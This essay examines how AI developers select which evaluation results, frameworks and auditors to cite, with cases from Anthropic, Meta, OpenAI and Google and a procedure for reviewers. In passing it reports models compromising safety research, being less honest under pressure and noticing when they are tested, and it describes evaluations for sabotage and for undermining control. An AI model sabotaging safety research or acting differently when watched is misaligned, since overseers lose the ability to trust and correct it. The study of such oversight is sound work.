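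The case for an innocent explanation is fairly strong here too. Nobody can measure this speed-up to within a few percent. In METR's main analysis, a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The staff who wrote the August report believed their estimate erred on the high side, so "less than two" may simply have been their best judgement. The public report also admitted some doubt. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

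It isn't obvious which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A slower pace looks safer, but a company about to sell shares to the public might have been happy to look fast. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This suggests that the company was already close to the threshold in August, though it doesn't show that its August statement was wrong at the time.

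### What the redactions hid

Alongside this review, METR published a broader study of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For about eleven weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

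Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details could help rival developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

This reason is believable, since a rival would want a description of how a company speeds up its research. It could also be a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. Despite the redactions, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, including the unwelcome ones, and it listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that something was missing, so the assessment doesn't meet the third condition for selective citation. But they had to take METR's word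 for much of it, and METR thought they had to do so "much more than would be ideal". Even METR wasn't sure what the evidence meant, because much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Missing evidence can mislead readers even when nobody intends it to. For example, developers don't usually publish scores for models they don't sell. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, in spring 2026, and then continued at its old rate. That argument became much harder to make once METR added the internal models, and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

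### When the hidden evidence was no worse

METR has also read unpublished evidence and found little gap between it and what was published. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, including passages withheld from the public. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, the four companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

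An argument can also be weak for reasons unrelated to hidden evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Readers could have made much the same complaint about the reasoning without seeing any confidential material.

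Anthropic has also published things that a company bent on looking safe would have left out. In its August report, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the bioweapons filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several more admissions, including that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz often criticises the company but credits it for disclosing these.

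These admissions count against the idea that Anthropic hides whatever looks bad. It could still be selective in a milder way, by admitting to incidents that might leak anyway and being vaguer about judgements that only insiders can check. METR's two findings, about monitoring and the factor of two, both concern such judgements. But two findings are too few to establish a pattern, and the science is so immature that two honest people could summarise the same private evidence quite differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about it that an outsider could verify.

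All of this evidence comes from companies that agreed to be examined. Anthropic let METR see more than most developers have shown anyone, so its gaps are the best documented, but they aren't necessarily larger than its rivals'.

### Twenty-seven tries on a leaderboard

The clearest example of a developer choosing the best of many results involves Meta and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operators rank models by these votes, and they let developers test unreleased models privately and then choose which to make public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's launch in April 2025.

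Some of the advantage from picking the best variant is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points. Among 27 equally good variants, noise alone would put the highest score about two standard deviations above their true level. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, choosing the best of ten variants could raise a developer's top score by about 100 points.

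The operators disputed those simulations and defended private testing. They argued that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more models than another, and that it makes no sense to show scores for models nobody can use. These arguments have some merit. Developers routinely try out many versions, and if one of the 27 is the best and the company releases it, users get a better model. New votes after the launch should also reduce the effect of a lucky early score. Singh and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

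However, this defence works only if the developer releases the model that won. Meta advertised the score of an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which had reached second place, but released a different version to the public. When the operators added the released version to the ranking, it came 32nd. Meta had labelled the advertised version as experimental, but the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. They changed their rules afterwards.

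Here there is also something like an admission. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun did not run the Llama team and had just left Meta to start another company, so this isn't quite a confession by the person responsible. But it is about a particular release, it comes from someone senior, and it agrees with what outsiders had already found. (Meta had denied a different accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.)

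This makes Llama 4 the best-supported case of deliberate selection. Meta had many results to choose from, could see them before choosing, and gained a great deal from the choice. However, Chatbot Arena measures how much people like a model's answers, not how safe the model is, so this is not an example of a developer selecting safety results. It does make that more believable, because it shows that a large developer has selected evidence in this way when a good ranking was valuable.

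### When the safety tests cover another version

A developer can also publish full safety results for one version of a product but none for another. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking together with GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for difficult tasks. OpenAI's announcement included benchmark scores for Pro's abilities, but its system card covered only Thinking. Critics complained that OpenAI had released what was probably the world's best system for some dangerous kinds of work, such as biological research, without publishing any safety tests for it.

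The critics soon corrected part of this. They had thought the practice was recent, but it went back at least to o3-pro in 2025, when other people complained about it. They had also treated Pro as a separate model, but it is more likely the same model as Thinking with an added system that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best answer.

OpenAI had explained its reasoning for earlier models. It referred users of o3-pro to the system card for o3, because the underlying model was the same. In the system card for GPT-5, it called the ordinary version's safety results "strong proxies" for those of the Pro version, so it didn't repeat the tests.

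Whether this is reasonable depends on the test. If a model reliably refuses to help with a crime, it will probably still refuse when it makes several attempts. Extra attempts matter more in tests of dangerous abilities, because they are supposed to make a system more capable. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time would solve it 76% of the time with four independent attempts, if it could always recognise a correct answer. Real systems gain less, partly because they sometimes pick the wrong answer, but a developer can't assume the gain is negligible.

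OpenAI seems to have recognised this. For GPT-5, it ran its biological tests on the Pro version because the ordinary version was already close to the "High" risk threshold in its safety framework, and extra attempts might have raised the result. That was the right place to make an exception, and it counts against the suspicion that OpenAI leaves out Pro versions to avoid bad news. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the critics found no public sign that OpenAI had done the same or explained why it hadn't needed to.

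In OpenAI's defence, a thorough safety test of the ordinary model should already account for the Pro version's abilities, since anyone can imitate that version by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. This holds only if the testers gave the model that many attempts, and readers need to know that they did. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a related point about o3-pro. He argued that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters, so a company that skips a full assessment because the results would hardly differ should say so.

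Cost and habit, rather than a wish to deceive, could explain the GPT-5.4 case. The tests are expensive to run on Pro, and OpenAI had handled earlier Pro versions in much the same way. No one outside OpenAI knows what the missing results would have been, so we can't say this gap favoured OpenAI in the way that Anthropic's withheld examples favoured Anthropic. Even the critics thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. But OpenAI did benefit from advertising the abilities of the stronger system while documenting the safety of the weaker one.

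Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while boasting that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such a report for every major new model. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was forthcoming, and it later published one.

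Kronlund found that bond issuers often delayed their less favourable ratings until after the sale. A late report affects early users of a model similarly. But Kronlund could compare the delayed ratings with the prompt ones, whereas for Gemini we know only that the report was late. A rushed launch would explain that just as well as an attempt to hold back unfavourable results. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late that year.

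### Bad news under a good headline

A developer can report a bad result and still make it easy to overlook. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that Mythos 5 was less safe than older models in several respects. In tests by the UK government's AI safety institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely to compromise safety research, which means working against attempts to test it. It was also worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm.

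All of these results came from Anthropic's own system card. Simula's researchers complain that Anthropic disclosed them quietly under a reassuring headline, and call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem common among the leading developers.

At most, this is selective citation for readers who read only the headline. How misleading the headline was depends partly on the absolute rates, which a ratio leaves out. A sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, and only the second would make a generally reassuring summary hard to defend. People can also disagree honestly about how to summarise a model that has improved in some ways and got worse in others.

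The similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation doesn't help much to identify the motive. Both companies have the same reason to lead with good news, but they could also have settled on the same format by imitation. The best evidence that a developer can write differently is that Anthropic later did, reporting in its summary for Mythos 5.1 that the model was less honest under pressure.

Simula did find one change that looks more like selection. Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, meaning data that included test material. A developer that stops reporting something it used to report can't easily claim that it doesn't know how. Simula judged, however, that Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did.

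### Accurate scores on chosen tests

Developers willing to mislead people about their models might also inflate their scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked for this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It ran one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
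|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the check could detect only large exaggerations. Epoch AI's own scores have standard errors of two to three points, so a published score would have to differ from Epoch AI's by roughly four to six points for the difference to be significant.

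The gaps may slightly favour the developers. Mistral hadn't published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least six of the seven would be too high about 6% of the time. This is at most weak evidence of inflation, and a difference of about one point hardly matters to anyone choosing a model.

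These results are good evidence that developers don't make up their GPQA scores, but developers could still be very selective about which results they publish. Epoch AI checked whether published scores were right, not whether developers had left others out. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score in the table is probably about right, but Meta used a different version of the model to get its place on Chatbot Arena. Both results could be accurate, and checking the GPQA score would not have warned a reader that the Arena result came from another version.

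GPQA is also one of the riskiest tests for a developer to cheat on. Researchers have access to the questions, many companies report their scores, and outsiders such as Epoch AI rerun the test, so an inflated score would soon embarrass whoever published it. For a developer that wants to look good, leaving a test out is less risky than inflating a score. Outsiders can rarely check safety test results in this way.

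Even this table is missing one score. Mistral was the only one of the eight developers that hadn't published a GPQA result for its model, and its model did worst. That would happen by chance one time in eight. The model was also the oldest of the eight, from July 2024, when fewer companies reported GPQA, so its age alone may explain the coincidence.

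## Can developers choose their own safety framework, certificate or auditor?

For the most part, developers write their own safety frameworks, decide which certificates to seek and pick their own auditors. Laws in California and the European Union now limit these choices, mostly by requiring developers to disclose them to the public or a regulator. The term "forum shopping" describes only some of these choices well.

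### Frameworks under California law

Before 2026, no US law in force required a developer to have a safety framework or to follow one it had published. Since January 2026, California's *SB 53* has required large developers to write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. They must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

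The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside testers and protecting unreleased models from theft. But the law leaves nearly all the content to the developer. It doesn't set thresholds, specify tests or define how much risk is acceptable. A company could arguably meet the requirement on outside testers by explaining that it seldom uses them. Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

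The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and that involves certain dangers, such as help with weapons or a model escaping control. A framework can therefore leave out bias and privacy and still comply.

A developer can now be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. This is a drawback of enforcing promises that companies write for themselves, though unenforced promises have little value either.

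SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That could cover a report that misleads by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. But the ban exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a prosecutor would have the difficult task of showing why the company left something out.

A developer that writes its own safety framework has more control than a plaintiff who goes forum shopping, which only means picking the court. The developer also writes the rules and judges whether it has followed them, at least until a prosecutor intervenes.

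### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised theirs

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in each category and would not release one that remained above medium after safeguards. In 2024, GPT-4o scored just inside the medium range for persuasion, the only category in which it rose above low. In February 2025, OpenAI kept the model behind its Deep Research tool out of its API, which other companies use to build on its models, while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework.

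OpenAI said it would now track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It planned to deal with persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change looked like a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

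There are reasonable arguments for and against including persuasion in a safety framework. Persuasion is hard to test in a laboratory, as Anthropic found with its inconclusive manipulation result for Mythos 5.1. But Google DeepMind considered much the same problem and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

The old persuasion category had not blocked any release, so it's hard to argue that OpenAI dropped it to get a particular model out. OpenAI also announced the change, which means the change itself wasn't selective citation. But if OpenAI later reports that a model stays below every threshold in its framework, that claim no longer covers persuasion, and a reader who doesn't know the framework's history has no reason to notice.

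The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any such change.

In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that those protections had to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic did list the change in the published policy, and the old requirement may have been unrealistic, if hardly any company can stop a trusted engineer from stealing a model. Even so, Anthropic should have discovered this before the requirement was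 about to apply.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise, in place since 2023, to pause if a model crossed a threshold and the company could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds that trigger action, the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm.

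Anthropic's argument for the change is serious, but any developer could use it to abandon any burdensome promise. The new policy did add a commitment to publish regular risk reports in return. Without those reports, METR could not have found that the figure described as "less than two" was 1.97.

SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It is therefore now illegal in California for the largest developers to change a threshold without disclosing it, which is the clearest of the five cases of selective citation described earlier, though they can still change one for a bad reason if they disclose it.

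### One chapter out of three

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to makers of the most advanced models.

Companies can sign the chapters separately. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and some smaller companies had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign at all, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

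xAI said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright rules overreach. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Neither reason is absurd. Many people who care about dangerous capabilities have no firm view on copyright, and a company can sincerely support one chapter and oppose another.

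A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law and show by other means that it does, for example by comparing its measures with those in the code and explaining the differences. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the law up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

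Of the choices covered here, this one most resembles forum shopping in court. Like a patent owner choosing a court, an AI developer in Europe can choose among procedures but not among laws, and the choice is public. But it isn't clear that opting out of the code makes things easier for a company. The company can then design its own measures, but it is less certain that the Commission will accept them. A company that expected to do badly under any close inspection might well prefer to sign the code and follow its measures.

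The code also limits some other choices. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation about three months after it removed persuasion, an overlapping but not identical category, from its own framework. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models around the time of release. These reports partly address the problem that only the developer has the full record, although most of what the AI Office receives stays confidential.

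### Certificates about the organisation

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body to check its system for managing AI. The certification body doesn't test the company's models, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one sells a much more dangerous model.

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under the headline "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". The announcement explains that the certificate covers the company's AI management system. The phrase "for responsible AI" fairly describes the standard's purpose, but someone who sees only the headline could easily mistake it for a test result and think that an outside body had found Anthropic's AI to be responsible. The ambiguity does little harm in Anthropic's case because the company publishes a great deal of other evidence about its models, but it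 would be a bigger problem in a headline from a company that published nothing else.

The policy researcher Dean Ball makes the best argument for certifying organisations in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball points out that companies update their models almost weekly, so a judgement about one model soon goes out of date. Ball proposes overseeing the company instead, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. This is a reasonable case for assessing management as well as models.

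The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a similar guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, but doesn't certify anyone against it. A company can announce that it follows the framework even if no outsider has checked.

Stanford HAI reports a survey in which organisations named the rules that influence their responsible-AI practices. In 2025, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001 and 33% named NIST's framework, both new to the results that year. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, was still ahead at 60%, down from 65%. The survey covers organisations in general, most of which use AI rather than develop advanced models, and a standard can influence an organisation that holds no certificate and doesn't meet the requirements. Still, the figures suggest that both names have become familiar enough for buyers to recognise, which makes them more useful in a sales pitch.

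A company can shop among certification bodies for an easy one, but accreditation is supposed to hold them to a common minimum, so "forum shopping" doesn't describe certificates very well. The greater danger is that a company will answer a question about its model with a certificate that covers how the company is managed.

Newer certificates may narrow this gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint scheme that combines SOC 2, an established type of audit, with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and audited Anthropic for its ISO certificate, so she has an interest in the growth of this market.

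### Hiring an auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
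2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no deadlines until 3 December. The White House said that day that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their controls.

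A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor will check. This can be useful, since an auditor that arrives early can point out gaps while they are still easy to fix. But an auditor that helps to write the standards will later be judging its own work, and a company that already knows its auditor can write standards to suit that auditor's habits. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could adopt six different ones and all pass. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

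Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who may do the audits, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. In such a case, the auditor may have been strict and honest about everything it examined, but the developer selected what that would be when it agreed the scope.

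Developers have more freedom in choosing a scope than in choosing an auditor, because there are few auditors. Illinois has passed a law that requires AI safety audits, but the Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) says the profession that would do them does not yet exist. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. When several developers rely on the same few evaluators, each has a harder time finding a lenient one, but an evaluator with few possible clients also has reason not to upset them.

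Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported research on the risks of AI. A developer could reject a demanding evaluator because it sincerely doubted the evaluator's neutrality, or it could use those doubts as a pretext.

Hiring an auditor resembles forum shopping in that the developer chooses before it knows the result and usually announces the choice. Private arbitration is perhaps an even better comparison, because the parties also choose and pay the person who decides, and agree on which questions to ask. But both sides of a dispute have to agree on an arbitrator, while the people who might be harmed have no say in AI audits.

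### Which promise to measure against

OpenAI's first steps under the accord show how a developer can also choose among its own promises. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

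The work seems substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them, or to align them or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's review is unusually relevant to selective citation because it lets an outsider judge the scope and quality of tests that the developer normally chooses alone.

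But the access is limited in scope, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the four choices and the work itself, but complains that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

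If that is right, OpenAI had two standards to choose from and cited the one it met, which is like citing one benchmark out of two. Readers who had missed the September pledge would not know there was a second standard. A more generous reading is possible, because OpenAI calls this a first phase and a company has good security reasons to start small before it lets outsiders see everything. Mowshowitz also hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Whether it does will be better evidence about OpenAI's intentions than the wording of one announcement.

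OpenAI also agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This concession is valuable because an evaluator that can't see everything can still keep readers from being misled by telling them what it didn't see.

### Should certifiers compete?

Some people think developers should be able to choose their overseer from a market. In Ball's proposal, the government licenses several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer can ask one of them for certification. If certified, it is protected from lawsuits when customers misuse its models and hurt someone.

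Ball supports competition because he thinks nobody yet knows the best way to oversee advanced AI. A single government regulator would have to pick one approach and would probably be slow to change it. Several private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance, and people could then see which worked. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a compulsory version, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

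The argument against letting developers choose is that certifiers would compete for their business, and developers may prefer a certifier that is cheap and easy to please. Careful auditors already face this problem. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, argues that they need protection from being undercut by auditors who don't do the work properly. Credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, but issuers still shopped among them for favorable ratings.

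Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditor comes from vehicle inspections. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million emissions tests in New York State, where private garages decide whether a car passes. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Drivers want to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution, so a lenient garage wins customers without harming them much. AI safety certificates would create similar incentives whenever the people at risk are not the developer's customers. The comparison is imperfect because a garage serves thousands of drivers who get little public attention, while an AI certifier would have a few famous clients and could be ruined by one scandal.

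Ball expects this problem and proposes safeguards against what he calls a "race to the bottom". The government would review the private bodies regularly and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its legal protection.

These safeguards matter a great deal because a developer would get the same protection from lawsuits whichever licensed body certified it. Customers might pay extra for a strict certificate, but a developer that mainly wants the legal protection would probably choose the least demanding body that still has a licence. The real standard would therefore tend to be the minimum that the government enforces, which again raises the question of whether the government has the expertise to enforce it. Ball could fairly reply that noticing that a certifier has missed serious failures is easier than writing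 good technical standards from scratch. With rare catastrophes, though, the first serious failure may come too late to be a useful signal.

### When a developer chooses the stricter test

Developers don't always want the easiest examiner. A good developer may choose a hard one precisely because a worse rival could not pass. Suppose that half of all developers are good and half are poor, and that two auditors pass them at these rates:

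| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Good developers that pass | 90% | 99% |
| Poor developers that pass | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that a developer is good, given a pass | 82% | 52% |

The last row shows the case where good and poor developers are equally likely to use each auditor. Readers then learn a lot from a strict auditor's pass but almost nothing from a lenient auditor's, because they already knew there was a 50% chance that the developer was good.

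If readers know which auditor is strict, a good developer has reason to choose it and accept the extra risk of failing. Poor developers will mostly stay away from it, so choosing the lenient auditor begins to look like a bad sign. If readers can't tell the auditors apart, a pass from either is worth the same. The good developer might as well take the 99% chance of passing with the lenient auditor, and the poor one will certainly choose that auditor too. Competition can therefore raise or lower standards, depending largely on whether readers can see how strict each auditor is.

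Even when readers can see that a developer made a lenient choice, the reason may be innocent. A small company may be unable to afford the strict audit, and Desai warns that very expensive assessments could shut such companies out.

Anthropic's choice of METR looks like a strict one. METR had already publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports when the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get employee-like access. Five days after the announcement, METR published a critical review of another risk report. METR will also publish the results of its assessments.

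Anthropic sets out what it expects of evaluators, including that they not own shares in the company they are evaluating. It has also hired SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is the less obvious choice because it has a business group that helps companies use Claude. That group is small compared with the rest of Accenture, so it may not affect the firm's judgement, but Accenture's criticism of Anthropic deserves more weight than its praise.

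## How can a reviewer detect selection?

An outside reviewer can list the tests that bear on a safety claim before reading the results, then check which ones the developer reported and what has changed since its last report. This comparison can show that a report is unrepresentative, and it often raises good questions for the developer. It seldom shows why the developer left something out, and it can't reveal results that nobody outside the company knows about.

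### The procedure

1. Write down the safety claim in the developer's own words.
2. List the tests that could support or undermine it, using the developer's safety framework, its previous report, rivals' reports and public collections of benchmarks.
3. Mark each test as reported, run but unreported, not run, or unknown.
4. Follow the report's links, look for later additions, and correct the marks.
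5. Compare the report with the previous one, looking for changes in tests, metrics, numbers of attempts, thresholds and comparisons.
6. Check whether the version that the developer tested is the one it offers to users.
7. If enough independent scores exist, calculate how likely the developer's choice of tests would be by chance.

A reviewer has to list the tests that bear on a claim before reading the results, because otherwise they may build the list around whatever seems to be missing. That is much the same mistake as choosing an analysis after seeing the data. The claim also has to be specific, because hundreds of tests could bear on "our model is safe", but perhaps a dozen bear on "our model can't attack a well-defended computer network by itself".

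The marks in step 3 come from medicine. When medical reviewers combine the results of many trials, they make a grid of trials and outcomes and note why each missing result is missing. A missing result for pain biases the overall estimate if the researchers measured pain, found no benefit and left the result out, but not if they never measured it.

A test belongs under "not run" if the developer says it didn't run it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company skipped a set of hacking challenges for GPT-5.5 Pro because the ordinary version had already saturated them. To put a test under "run but unreported", the reviewer needs some trace of the result, such as a remark by an outside tester, or the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. Most gaps will end up under "unknown", and the reviewer should leave them there instead of guessing.

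### Two system cards, eleven weeks apart

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026 and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. They make a fair comparison because both cover flagship models and use the same safety framework. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. (OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.)

The framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. For these, OpenAI described 15 of its own tests in the April card and 18 in the July card. Eleven tests appear in both, two of them with new tasks. Four of the April tests are missing from the July card, which adds seven new ones. The table shows the four missing tests and some other changes.

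| | GPT-5.5 card | GPT-5.6 card | Explanation in the newer card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench, a coding test | Reported | Dropped | Becoming saturated |
| OPQA, a test of solving OpenAI's past research problems | Reported | Dropped | Some problems were unsolvable under test conditions |
| Cyber range, attacks on simulated networks | 14 of 15 scenarios passed | Missing | None |
| Gain in biochemistry knowledge over the previous model | 1.35 points | Missing | None |
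| Tests by CAISI, a US government body | Summarised | Missing | None |
| Threshold for predicting protein binding | 50% | 30% | Expert survey, but no mention of the old threshold |
| Threshold for designing DNA | 80% | 90% | Expert survey, but no mention of the old threshold |
| GPT-5.5's rate of remarking that it was being tested | 22.1% | 43% | None |

OpenAI explained why it left out two of the four missing tests. Dropping OPQA doesn't look self-serving, because the best score in the April card was reassuringly low, at 5.8%.

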